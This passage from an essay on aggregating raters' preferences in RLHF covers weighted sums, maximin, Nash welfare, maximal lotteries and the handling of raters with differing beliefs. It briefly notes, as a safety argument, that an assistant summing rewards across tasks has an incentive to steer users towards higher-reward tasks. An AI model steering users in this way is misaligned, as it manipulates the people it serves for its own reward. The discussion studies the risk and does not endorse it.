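The same problem can arise across prompts if the developer settles each unranked choice independently. Maximin, applied separately to two prompts, gave a policy that both raters would agree to change, because it implied different weights for each prompt. To avoid this, the whole policy must be Pareto-optimal, and such a policy maximises some fixed weighted sum. A developer with an incomplete aggregate therefore still has to act on a set of weights, but the aggregate separates the weights that unanimity supports from the ones the developer had to choose.

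Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a safety reason to leave some choices permanently unranked. If an assistant adds up rewards across all the tasks it gets, it has an incentive to steer users towards tasks that earn more reward. They propose that the assistant rank outcomes only within the same sequence of tasks, and leave outcomes from different sequences unranked. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. The proposal is compatible with the comparison data, since Bradley–Terry training uses only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the labels give no basis for ranking a good answer to one prompt against a good answer to another.

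Developers can also train more than one policy. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) starts from several reward functions and looks for a small portfolio of policies to cover every non-negative weighting of them. A policy that uses the same weights on every prompt avoids the inconsistency that comes from filling each gap in the ranking separately. Whoever picks a policy from the portfolio then chooses the weights.

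## The case for nonlinear aggregation

Besides dropping completeness, another way to avoid a single weighted sum is to keep a complete ranking and the unanimity premise but drop the requirement that the aggregate maximise expected utility. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave the best-known reason for doing this. Suppose the only responses are y1, worth 1 to rater 1 and 0 to rater 2, and y2, worth the reverse. A sum with equal weights gives y1, y2 and a coin flip between them the same score, even though only the coin flip gives both raters a chance. With unequal weights, the response that favours the more heavily weighted rater scores highest. No weights rank the coin flip above both responses. Diamond thought the flip was better because it is fairer, and concluded that independence is a reasonable demand on one person's preferences but not on a group's.

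Harsanyi replied in the 1970s that people who decide on behalf of others have, if anything, more reason to follow the axioms of rational choice. Whichever way the coin lands, one rater gets everything and the other gets nothing. If those two outcomes are equally good, it is hard to see why flipping a coin would be better than choosing one of them directly.

The philosopher John Broome suggested a way to accept Diamond's intuition and keep independence. If losing to favouritism is worse for someone than losing a fair draw, then the two losses are different outcomes, and an expected-utility maximiser can prefer the coin flip. This doesn't help with an ordinary reward model, because it scores the text of a response, and the text of y1 is the same whether a coin or a biased developer chose it.

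### Fairness before and after the draw

Diamond cares about the raters' chances before the coin lands, while other egalitarians care about how people end up. Suppose one coin flip gives both raters 1 or both 0, and another gives 1 to one rater and 0 to the other. Each rater has an expected utility of 0.5 either way, so both are indifferent between the flips. Someone who cares about equal results prefers the first flip, because it never leaves one rater better off than the other. That preference violates Pareto indifference, while Diamond's violates only independence.

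For reward models, the choice between these views comes down to where the expectation goes. Let F be a nonlinear function that combines the raters' utilities, such as the minimum. A designer can apply it at either of two levels:

$$\text{policy level: } F\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u_1(y)], \dots, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u_n(y)]\big) \qquad \text{response level: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[F(u_1(y), \dots, u_n(y))\big].$$

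| Option | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Policy-level minimum | Response-level minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| coin flip, y1 or y2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| y3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| y4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The policy-level minimum satisfies Pareto preference. If every rater's expected utility is at least as high under one policy as under another, the lowest expected utility is also at least as high. The same holds for any F that never falls when one of its inputs rises. But the policy-level minimum violates independence. It ranks y1 and y2 equally, yet an even mix of y1 and y2 gives 0.5, while mixing y2 with itself gives 0. Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that no scalar reward can reproduce this ranking.

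The response-level minimum is a scalar reward, so it satisfies independence, but, as before, it ranks y3 above a coin flip even though both raters prefer the coin flip. By Harsanyi's theorem, every response-level rule has this kind of problem unless F matches a weighted sum with non-negative weights on the available responses. You can therefore start to assess whether a nonlinear method respects unanimity about lotteries by checking if it takes expectations before or after applying F.

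The policy-level minimum fails strong Pareto. Choosing y1 40% of the time and y2 60% of the time gives raters 1 and 2 utilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Rater 1 is indifferent between this and y3, and rater 2 prefers it, but the minimum is 0.4 in both cases. Leximin fixes this by comparing the second-lowest utilities when the lowest are equal, but it is not continuous.

The appeal of the before-draw view relative to the after-draw view also depends on how often the draw happens. If the same two people use a chatbot thousands of times, a policy that picks y1 or y2 with equal probability gives each of them their preferred response about half the time. But if the prompt is an important question asked only once, the person who loses the draw has no later draws to make up for it.

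### Maximin training

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the policy-level minimum to language models. Their method sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward rᵤ to each group u, and then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where β is now the weight of the penalty and π_ref is the model before this stage. The expectation covers prompts as well as responses, so the method avoids the mistake of applying maximin to each prompt separately. The penalty is the same for every group. Between policies that diverge equally from the reference model, the objective therefore respects Pareto preference.

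They argue against a single reward by showing that, with enough data, ordinary training on several groups fits a reward that reproduces the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the raters. They prove that the learned reward's distance from a group's own reward is at least proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The fit is therefore worst for small groups with unusual preferences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) similarly argues, using controlled preference data, that averaging systematically disadvantages minority groups.

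The experiments in *MaxMin-RLHF* used GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter model called Tulu 2, both small by current standards. In one test on film reviews, most of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and cared little about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and cared little about tone. Training on a single reward produced very positive reviews but did not satisfy the minority's preference for short ones.

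This is good evidence against weighting groups by their share of the raters, but not against weighted sums in general. Short, positive reviews suit both groups, and a sum with enough weight on the minority would also favour such reviews. The lower bound doesn't support maximin either. It compares the trained model with one tailored to a single group, and when the groups' ideal policies differ, no single policy can match them all.

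Later work found that maximin training can fail the groups it should protect. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority's scores fell as its share of the population shrank, and approached the majority's only when that share reached about 20%. This happens because a group with few labels gets an inaccurate reward model, so the policy maximises the wrong reward for that group. The paper's method learns a set of shared traits from everyone's labels and uses each group's own labels only to estimate how much that group values each trait. It improved win rates over the original maximin method by up to 20%.

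Maximin is also closely related to weighted sums. As *MPO* (2025) points out, minimising a weighted sum over its weights gives the maximin objective. In the necklace example, the long answer is worth 1 to Ada and 0.5 to Ben, and the short one is worth 0.7 to Ada and 1 to Ben. The best policy scores 0.85 with equal weights and 0.9 with 80% of the weight on Ada. The best achievable score is lowest, at 0.8125, when Ada has 62.5% of the weight, and maximin guarantees both raters exactly this score. These weights are in the same 5 to 3 ratio as before, and they still depend on the available responses.

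Developers can also use a minimum to evaluate a model. *APPA* (2026) averages each group's alignment score over all test questions and then reports the lowest average. A model that favours one group on half the questions and another group on the rest can score well on this measure. It would score badly if the evaluation took the lowest group score on each question and then averaged those scores.

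### Nash welfare

Maximin ranks responses only by the utility of the worst-off rater. Nash welfare, the product of the raters' utilities, is a compromise between maximin and the sum. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. With two raters, both responses have a sum of 4, but their products are 4 and 3, so the equal response has higher Nash welfare.

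Maximin also ranks the equal response higher, so this pair doesn't distinguish the two rules. If the equal response is worth only 1.7 to each rater, its product drops to 2.89, and Nash welfare ranks the unequal response higher, while maximin still ranks the equal one higher. Under Nash welfare, a large gain for one rater can therefore outweigh a small loss for another, but the gain must be larger when the rater who loses is already badly off.

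Nash welfare, the product of the raters' utilities, also depends on whether it is computed for the whole policy or for each response. A policy that flips a coin between responses worth (3, 1) and (1, 3) to two raters gives each an expected utility of 2, so its policy-level Nash welfare is 2 × 2 = 4. At the response level, the product is 3 for either response, so a certain response worth 1.9 to each rater, with a product of 3.61, ranks above the coin flip even though both raters prefer the flip. As long as utilities are positive, the policy-level product satisfies strong Pareto, unlike the policy-level minimum.

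### Power means and other curved rewards

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose a family of rules that runs from the minimum through the average to the maximum:

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_N) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\alpha r_i}\Big).$$

At α = 0 the rule is defined as the plain average. It approaches the minimum as α falls towards minus infinity and the maximum as α rises towards infinity. Its name comes from the fact that its exponential is a power mean of the raters' exponentiated rewards. Park and colleagues justify the family with axioms from social choice theory, including the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people. Only values of α at or below zero fit that principle, since positive values reward inequality.

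The method computes this number for each response and then maximises its expectation, so it aggregates at the response level. Even mild aversion to inequality can then break Pareto preference. With α = −1, y1 and y2 each get a reward of 0.38 and y3 gets 0.4. The trained policy would choose y3 over the coin flip, although both raters prefer the flip by 0.5 to 0.4.

A defender could question whether the rewards are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities at all. A reward fitted to comparisons measures how consistently a rater prefers one response to another, which needn't match the rater's attitude to gambles. Park and colleagues also give a version of their rule without the logarithm. It ranks single responses in the same order, and at α = −1 it is the average of 1 − e^(−rᵢ) over the raters. If 1 − e^(−rᵢ) is each rater's real utility, the coin flip is worth 0.316 to each rater and y3 is worth 0.330.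 They would then prefer y3 to the flip, and the rule, though nonlinear in the learned rewards, would be a weighted sum of the utilities that Harsanyi's theorem is about.

Applying a nonlinear function to each reward before adding them makes more sense when the rewards measure qualities of a response rather than people's preferences. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2B on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward, after doubling negative harmlessness rewards and replacing each positive one, r, with log(1 + r). With a larger model as the judge and ties excluded, this version beat training on the plain sum in 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness.

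This rule also works at the response level, where it favors making every answer slightly harmful over making half the answers very harmful and half very safe, even when the average harmlessness is the same. A developer may want this, and it overrides no one's preferences, because harmlessness isn't a rater. But the plain sum gave both rewards equal weight, so some of the improvement may come from counting harm more heavily and not from the curve.

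### Raters who look at different parts of the distribution

So far the raters have maximised expected utility and only the aggregate has departed from it. Nguyen (2026), in *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences*, lets the raters depart from it too. Everyone uses the same scale for how good an outcome is, but each person judges a lottery by one quantile. Someone who looks at the 10% quantile asks what score the lottery beats nine times out of ten, and someone who looks at the 50% quantile cares about the typical result. Nguyen studies groups that evaluate a lottery X by a weighted average of its quantiles,

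$$W(X) = \int_0^1 Q_u[X]\,d\mu(u),$$

where Q_u[X] is the quantile at level u and μ says how much weight each level gets. This is policy-level aggregation, because a quantile depends on the whole lottery.

If one rater judges policies by the 10% quantile and another by the 50% quantile, compromising on the 30% quantile violates Pareto preference. Suppose policy A's answers score 1 in 20% of cases and 5 in the rest, while policy B's score 1.1 in 40% and 5.1 in the rest. B is higher at both the 10% and the 50% quantile, so both raters prefer it. At the 30% quantile, A scores 5 and B scores 1.1, so the compromise picks A. Nguyen proves that the rule satisfies Pareto preference exactly when all the weight falls on levels that some rater uses, and strong Pareto exactly when every such level also gets some weight.

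With finitely many raters, this again gives a weighted sum, but of the raters' quantiles instead of their expected utilities. The rule's linearity comes partly from Nguyen's other axioms, not from unanimity alone. The example also makes the compromise look better than the raters, because B doubles the share of poor answers and neither rater's criterion reflects the change.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

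Other proposals avoid utilities and use the share of raters who prefer one response to another. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what standard training does with such data. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. The Borda scores are proportional to 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green, so red gets the highest reward, although three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would win, so an option that nobody ranks first changes the result.

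A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. Let M(y, y′) be the share of raters who prefer y to y′ minus the share who prefer y′ to y. The lottery p is maximal if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\;y'\sim q}\big[M(y,y')\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } q.$$

If one response beats every other in a majority vote, as blue does here, the maximal lottery always picks it. Otherwise the majorities may form a cycle. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example in which 100 delegates vote on budget proposals. Proposal A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The maximal lottery picks A and B with probability 1/6 each and C with probability 2/3. (It never picks a fourth proposal, D.) Each of the three probabilities is proportional to the margin between the other two proposals,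 as in rock, paper, scissors with unequal stakes.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards the same target. (The name refers to John Nash's equilibrium in games and has nothing to do with Nash welfare.) It treats alignment as a contest between two policies, where each tries to produce responses that raters prefer to the other's:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

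Halpern and colleagues note that the solution is the maximal lottery when there is one prompt, finitely many responses and no KL penalty. They also point out a weakness, which is that adding a near-copy of a response can change the lottery, however close the copy is, even though adding an exact copy does no harm. Near-copies are common when a language model generates the candidates.

These methods give up transitivity but still add up raters' preferences. A table can represent each rater's preferences, with 1 where the row's response is better than the column's, −1 where it is worse, and 0 for a tie. Adding the raters' tables gives the majority margins, which determine how the group ranks any two lotteries. Brandl and Brandt call this pairwise utilitarianism. They prove that, with at least five options and a rich enough variety of possible preferences, it is the only rule that satisfies strong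 Pareto, treats all people alike, and ranks the lotteries over any set of options by people's preferences over those lotteries alone. Kenneth Arrow had shown that if the group's preferences must be transitive, only a dictatorship can satisfy the first and last of these conditions.

Under the theorem, each person must prefer lottery p to lottery q exactly when a draw from p is more likely to beat a draw from q than to lose to it, regardless of how much better or worse the result is. If raters maximise expected utility instead, a maximal lottery can be worse for all of them than another lottery. Suppose three specialised answers are each worth 1 to a different rater and 0 to the other two, and a bland answer is worth 0.2 to everyone. Two of the three raters prefer the bland answer to any given specialised one, so the maximal lottery always gives the bland answer. Picking a specialised answer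 at random would give each rater an expected utility of 0.33 instead of 0.2.

Intransitive preferences, like incomplete ones, are open to money-pump arguments. Brandl and Brandt reply that a group choosing among all mixtures at once can pick the maximal lottery and refuse to trade. This reply works for a developer who trains one policy on a fixed set of responses, but it is less reassuring for an agent that faces its options one pair at a time.

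### Scales, extreme raters and changes of mind

Defenders of the weighted sum point out that nonlinear rules also depend on how the developer measures utility. The table gives the probability of the long necklace answer under three policy-level rules when the short answer is the only alternative. Neither change alters Ada's preferences.

| Ada's utilities | Equal-weight sum | Maximin | Nash welfare |
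|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.7, as before | 0% | 37.5% | 0% |
| multiplied by ten | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| reduced by 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 67% |

The sum depends on the units but not on the zero point, Nash welfare depends on the zero point but not on the units, and maximin depends on both. The zero point is a particular problem for learned rewards, because adding a constant to one group's rewards leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off. A developer who uses maximin or Nash welfare therefore has to set the zero by convention, such as by giving the original model's answers an average reward of zero for every group. Park and colleagues mention a form of Nash welfare that first subtracts each rater's lowest reward, which makes the result depend on the worst response available.

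A second complaint is that maximin gives extreme raters too much power. If a hundred people share Ben's preferences and nobody shares Ada's, maximin still gives the long answer 37.5% of the time. Suppose a third rater, Cleo, dislikes all advice about jewellery and values the long answer at 0.10 and the short one at 0.11. Cleo is always the worst off, so Cleo's slight preference for the short answer means that everyone always gets it.

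Raters can also exploit maximin. In an example from Park and colleagues, raters each divide their support between two answers. All but one split it 20% to 80%, and the last splits it 60% to 40%. If the developer takes the lowest support for each answer and rescales, the result is 33% to 67%. By claiming a split of 87% to 13%, the last rater can move the result to 60% to 40%, however many others there are. With a simple average over 100 raters, the same lie would move the result by about a quarter of a percentage point. Park and colleagues propose charging raters according to how their reports affect the others, which makes honesty the best strategy. Applying maximin to groups instead of individuals also limits what one person can do, but the result then depends heavily on who defines the groups.

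The oldest objection is that someone who prefers a coin toss to either outcome will have the same reason to toss again after the coin lands. In a 1989 example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. After she tosses it, the loser asks her to toss again, pointing out that she still prefers a toss to just handing over the treat. If she agrees, she may never stop. Machina answers that the loser has already had a fair chance, and that the mother should take this into account.

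This problem can arise for an agent that replans at every step, but not for a chatbot that samples one answer and stops, because nothing happens between the chatbot's draw and its answer. Suppose the agent randomly picks a project that favours rater 1 and then applies policy-level maximin to what remains. Maximin will then favour drawing again. To stick with the project, the agent has to remember the chance that rater 2 had at the start, which a reward based only on the current situation can't reflect.

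The same dependence makes training awkward even for a chatbot. If the model gives y2 to half of its prompts, then y1 is the best answer to the other half, since it raises the worst-off rater from 0 to 0.5. If the model already gives y1 to half of them, another y1 does nothing for the worst-off rater. Under a policy-level rule, you can't score a response without knowing what the model does on other prompts. This is a real drawback, because scoring responses one at a time is the main convenience of a reward model.

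### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the weighted sum and its nonlinear rivals all treat the raters' preferences as the thing to satisfy. They think that preferences rest on people's reasons and values, so a rater's choice is better seen as evidence about those values than as a quantity to add up.

One argument against adding up raters' labels is that raters are often asked a narrower question than the one developers use the labels to answer. A rater told to pick the more harmless response might choose a refusal while wanting the other answer. Adding up such labels confuses a judgement about one norm with an overall preference. Another argument is that even sincere preferences, once aggregated, may not track people's welfare or what they could justify to each other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators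 sometimes have no underlying preference, and that developers should distinguish this from real disagreement.

Random labels are a particular problem for maximin. A reward model fitted to them gives every response about the same reward. If that reward is lower than everyone else's, all policies get the same maximin score, and the preferences of people who do care have no effect. In a weighted sum, the flat reward adds the same constant to every policy's score, so it doesn't change which policy is chosen.

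Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the step from "every rater chose this response" to "the aggregate should rank it higher". Both the sum and the policy-level rules depend on that step. The objection doesn't favour nonlinear rules over linear ones, since someone could accept it, use the labels to estimate people's welfare, and then add up the welfare. They propose instead that the people affected agree on norms for each role an AI system plays, with different systems following different norms. Ada and Ben, for example, might agree that an assistant should match the length of its answer to the question, even though they will never agree about the necklaces.

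## The case for overriding unanimity when raters expect different consequences

The weighted sum and its policy-level alternatives all rank one response above another when every rater prefers it. This rule is least convincing when raters prefer the same response only because they expect different consequences.

Medical advice shows the problem, because its value depends on what happens to the patient who follows it. Leonard Savage published a theory of choice for such cases in 1954, in which an act leads to different outcomes in different states of the world, such as the ways a patient's back might respond to exercise. Each rater ranks acts by expected utility, using their own probabilities for the states, so economists call this subjective expected utility.

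Suppose a patient with back pain asks a chatbot what to do. Advice A is to start hard exercise now, which will have one of two results. Under result a, the patient is soon back at work but still in pain. Under result b, the pain goes but the patient is off work for months. Advice B is a gentler treatment with a known, middling result. Rater 1 cares only about work, and rater 2 cares only about pain.

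| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of result a | 1 | 0 |
| Utility of result b | 0 | 1 |
| Probability that A leads to a | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected utility of A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Utility of B | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both raters vote for A because each expects the result that the other thinks unlikely. If they shared a probability p for result a, A would be worth p to rater 1 and 1 − p to rater 2. Those two numbers add to 1, so they can't both be above 0.7, and at most one rater would choose A. Their average is 0.5 whatever p is, so the equal-weight sum favours B by 0.7 to 0.5.

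A reward model trained on the votes can't tell this agreement from any other.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-modernising neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks that an organisation deciding whether to pay for it should give their agreement no weight.

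Raters can agree spuriously even when their beliefs differ only slightly. Suppose one rater thinks a drug has a 60% chance of working, another thinks 62%, and both agree that an independent random draw has an 82% chance of success. The first rater then gives the drug and the draw a 49.2% chance of both succeeding, and the second gives them 50.8%. If the second rater's favourite outcome follows when both succeed, and the first rater's favourite follows otherwise, both raters prefer this arrangement to the reverse. Each expects to gain less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 (the other's favourite) to 1 (their own), so a small disagreement about facts creates many spurious agreements, but not necessarily important ones.

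### Why an expected-utility aggregate must ignore someone

A developer might want a system that has its own consistent view of what is likely and what is good, and never contradicts a unanimous vote. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979 that these aims conflict, and Mongin proved a version of the result for Savage's theory in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995).

In the simplest case, there are two raters with different probabilities, and neither rater's utility function is a rescaled or reversed copy of the other's. If the aggregate maximises subjective expected utility and satisfies Pareto preference, it must copy one rater's beliefs and values. No such aggregate satisfies strong Pareto, because it is indifferent whenever the rater it copies is indifferent, even if the other rater has a preference.

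Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives a short proof that also covers larger groups. It allows the outcome in each state to be a lottery, so that acts can be mixed. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the aggregate's expected utility must then be a weighted sum of the raters' expected utilities, plus a constant. Set every utility to zero at one reference outcome. Acts that yield the same outcome x in every state involve no uncertainty, so they give

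$$u_0(x) = \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x).$$

Now take an act that yields x in state s and the reference outcome in every other state. Only state s contributes to its expected utility, so

$$p_0(s)\,u_0(x) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(s)\,u_i(x).$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(p_0(s) - p_i(s)\big)\,u_i(x) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } s.$$

If the raters' utilities are independent, every coefficient must be zero. So each rater either has zero weight or has the same probabilities as the aggregate.

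When utilities are independent, each rater has a pair of outcomes between which all the other raters are indifferent. If two acts differ only in when they yield one or the other of these outcomes, the other raters are indifferent between the acts too, and the aggregate has to rank them as the one interested rater does. It can't do this for two raters who assign different probabilities to the same event.

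The conflict arises only when raters disagree about both facts and values. If they share their beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem applies. If they share their utilities, the aggregate can keep those utilities and average the raters' probabilities, which satisfies every Pareto condition. With more than two raters, the conflict can also be avoided in some cases where neither their probabilities nor their utilities are independent.

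An ordinary reward model can avoid the impossibility because it scores responses and need not predict their consequences. Each rater has an expected utility for each response, and everyone can agree on how often a policy gives each response. Harsanyi's original theorem therefore applies with responses as the outcomes. In the back-pain case, adding the raters' expected utilities gives A a reward of 1.8 and B a reward of 1.4, which respects the vote.

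But no single belief about results can explain these rewards. Results a and b each have a summed utility of 1, so A leads to something worth 1 whatever happens, while B is worth 1.4. An agent that used these sums would recommend A, then switch to B as soon as it learned which result A would have, whichever it was. Mongin makes the similar but more general point that the paradox disappears if the utility of an outcome can depend on the state of the world, but that the aggregate then has no definite beliefs. This may be tolerable in a chatbot that only scores text, but it is a serious defect in an agent that plans by forecasting what its actions will do.

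### Counting only agreement that doesn't rest on conflicting beliefs

Mongin argues against following spurious unanimity because ranking A above B in the aggregate requires a reason. A preference alone isn't a reason, so the reason has to come from the raters' beliefs and values. Here the raters have opposing beliefs and opposing values, so their unanimous vote doesn't support A. That alone doesn't make B better, and choosing B requires a further judgement, such as giving the raters equal weight.

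Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that agreement based on different beliefs is suspect in a way that a trade based on different tastes is not, because tastes can't be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs mean that somebody may be mistaken. They count a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for every person. The vote for A fails this test. It would pass if both raters wanted result a, and one gave it a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.75, because a shared probability of 0.8 would lead both to choose A.

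Mongin would go further and discount some agreements that involve no uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect, the other wants only the second, and each thinks the bridge is worth it overall. Mongin says their agreement still should not count because their reasons conflict. This view is harder to accept, since both groups know exactly what they are getting. It would also undermine the unanimity premise even when people differ only in their values, and with it the case for a weighted sum.

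*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) restricts unanimity only where beliefs conflict. It gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85% sure of winning. So both prefer to fight, but Gilboa and colleagues don't think society should endorse the duel for that reason.

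Their restricted Pareto condition applies only to acts whose outcomes have probabilities that all raters agree on. If all raters are indifferent between two such acts, the aggregate must be too. They prove that the aggregate meets this condition exactly when its utility is a linear combination of the raters' utilities and its probability is a linear combination of their probabilities. The weights on probabilities must add up to 1, but they needn't match the weights on utilities. Either kind of weight can be negative unless the condition is strengthened.

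A condition about probabilities the raters agree on also determines the probabilities the aggregate assigns to events they disagree about. Suppose every rater gives some event a probability of one half. Then every rater is indifferent between getting x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and getting the reverse. The aggregate must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues build the general result from cases like this, assuming that any event can be divided into smaller events of any lower probability.

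In the back-pain case, weighting the raters' beliefs equally puts the probability of result a at 0.5. A is then worth 0.5 and B 0.7, so the aggregate overrides the raters' unanimous vote for A. But the condition doesn't always require overriding the vote. If the developer uses only rater 1's beliefs and gives rater 1's values 80% of the weight, A is worth 0.74 and wins. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* also derives separate averages for beliefs and values, but does so by restricting unanimity to beliefs that society could consider reasonable.

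### When averaging beliefs goes wrong

An aggregate that takes raters' probabilities at face value can be wrong even when the raters agree on them. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* gives an example in which two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it privately and put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Each person then states the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two).

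Someone who drew a white ball thinks the other person probably drew black, and so says 10%. If both say 10%, both must have drawn white, so the total is two and the correct probability is 100%. But any average of their answers is 10%. If they compared answers, each would realise what the other had drawn and change their mind.

Raters who judge medical advice separately may be in the same position, because each may know about a different risk. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this objection against the restricted Pareto condition. It adds that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition already knows enough to pool their private information.

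Raters can also reach the same belief for conflicting reasons. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) describes people who all expect Brexit to harm the British economy. Some trust the government's advisers and think they predicted harm, while others think the advisers wrongly denied it. Restricted Pareto accepts agreement based on this shared belief, even though the reasons for it conflict.

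Dietrich's other objection is that averaged beliefs don't respond consistently to new evidence. In one version of the duel, everyone first thinks gentleman 2 might have a superior weapon, then learns that he doesn't. The table shows the probability that gentleman 1 would win.

| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1's belief | 85% | 94% |
| Gentleman 2's belief | 15% | 50% |
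| Average first, then update | 50% | 83% |
| Update first, then average | 50% | 72% |

With the group utilities in Dietrich's example, the duel is worth fighting if this probability is above 80%, so whether the group averages before or after updating changes the decision. A developer who collects raters' forecasts once and then deploys a model that keeps updating on new evidence would face the same problem.

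Geometric averaging avoids this problem. For two equally weighted people, it multiplies their probabilities for each state, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives about 80% in either order, just enough to favour the duel. Dietrich proves that, with at least three states, combining utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically is the only continuous method that always updates correctly and respects unanimous indifference when people share all their beliefs.

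Geometric averaging has its own drawbacks. A single rater whose belief has positive weight can rule out a state for everyone by giving it a probability of zero. The result can also depend on how finely the developer divides the possible states. In the back-pain case, both kinds of average give 0.5, so the choice between them doesn't affect the advice.

### Letting the weights follow the better forecaster

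Critch and Russell instead respect unanimity even when beliefs conflict. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which is effectively a bet on the colour.

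A robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can't follow that policy. If Alice has more than two-thirds of the weight, she always gets the whole cake, and if she has less than one-third, Bob does. Between those values, the robot always splits the cake. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, two options tie, but even if the robot breaks the tie differently for each colour, it can't give both people 27.

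Their theorem describes what the robot has to do instead. A policy is Pareto-optimal, judging each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, exactly when there are starting weights wᵢ such that at every point it maximises

$$\sum_i w_i\;P_i(\text{observations so far} \mid \text{actions so far})\;\mathbb{E}_i[u_i \mid \text{history}].$$

The middle factor is the probability that person i assigned to what the robot has seen. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake makes the ratio of her weight to his 9:1, so Alice gets the whole cake. If everyone has the same beliefs, this factor is the same for everyone and the ratios between the weights don't change, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

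In the proof, an imaginary weighted coin decides whether the world works as Alice or Bob believes, and only that person's utility counts. The expected payoff of this gamble is the weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, so the same policies maximise both. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule changes the probability that the robot is in Alice's world, and that probability serves as her weight. This is consistent with the earlier result that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum, because the initial weights are still fixed.

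Shifting the weights also removes the inconsistency in the back-pain case. With equal weights, A has an average expected value of 0.9 and B has 0.7, so the agent initially prefers A. If the agent learns that A would lead to result a, rater 1's share of the weight rises to 0.9. A is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and B is still worth 0.7, so the agent still prefers A. By symmetry, it would also prefer A after learning that the result would be b.

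A drawback is that raters who predict facts more accurately gain influence over values. Suppose an agent handles three similar cases in turn, and rater 1 gave each actual result a probability of 0.9 while rater 2 gave it 0.1. If the raters started with equal weights and both treat the cases as independent, the ratio of their weights is now 729 to 1. Rater 2's concern about pain then has almost no effect on later advice, even though rater 2's mistakes were about medicine. Both raters would have accepted this arrangement at the start because each expected to gain influence.

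The theorem also assumes that the people know one another's beliefs and still disagree. The two people at the urn wouldn't meet this condition, because hearing each other's answer would change their minds. So the theorem suits disagreements that persist after discussion better than the labels of raters who have never discussed their beliefs.

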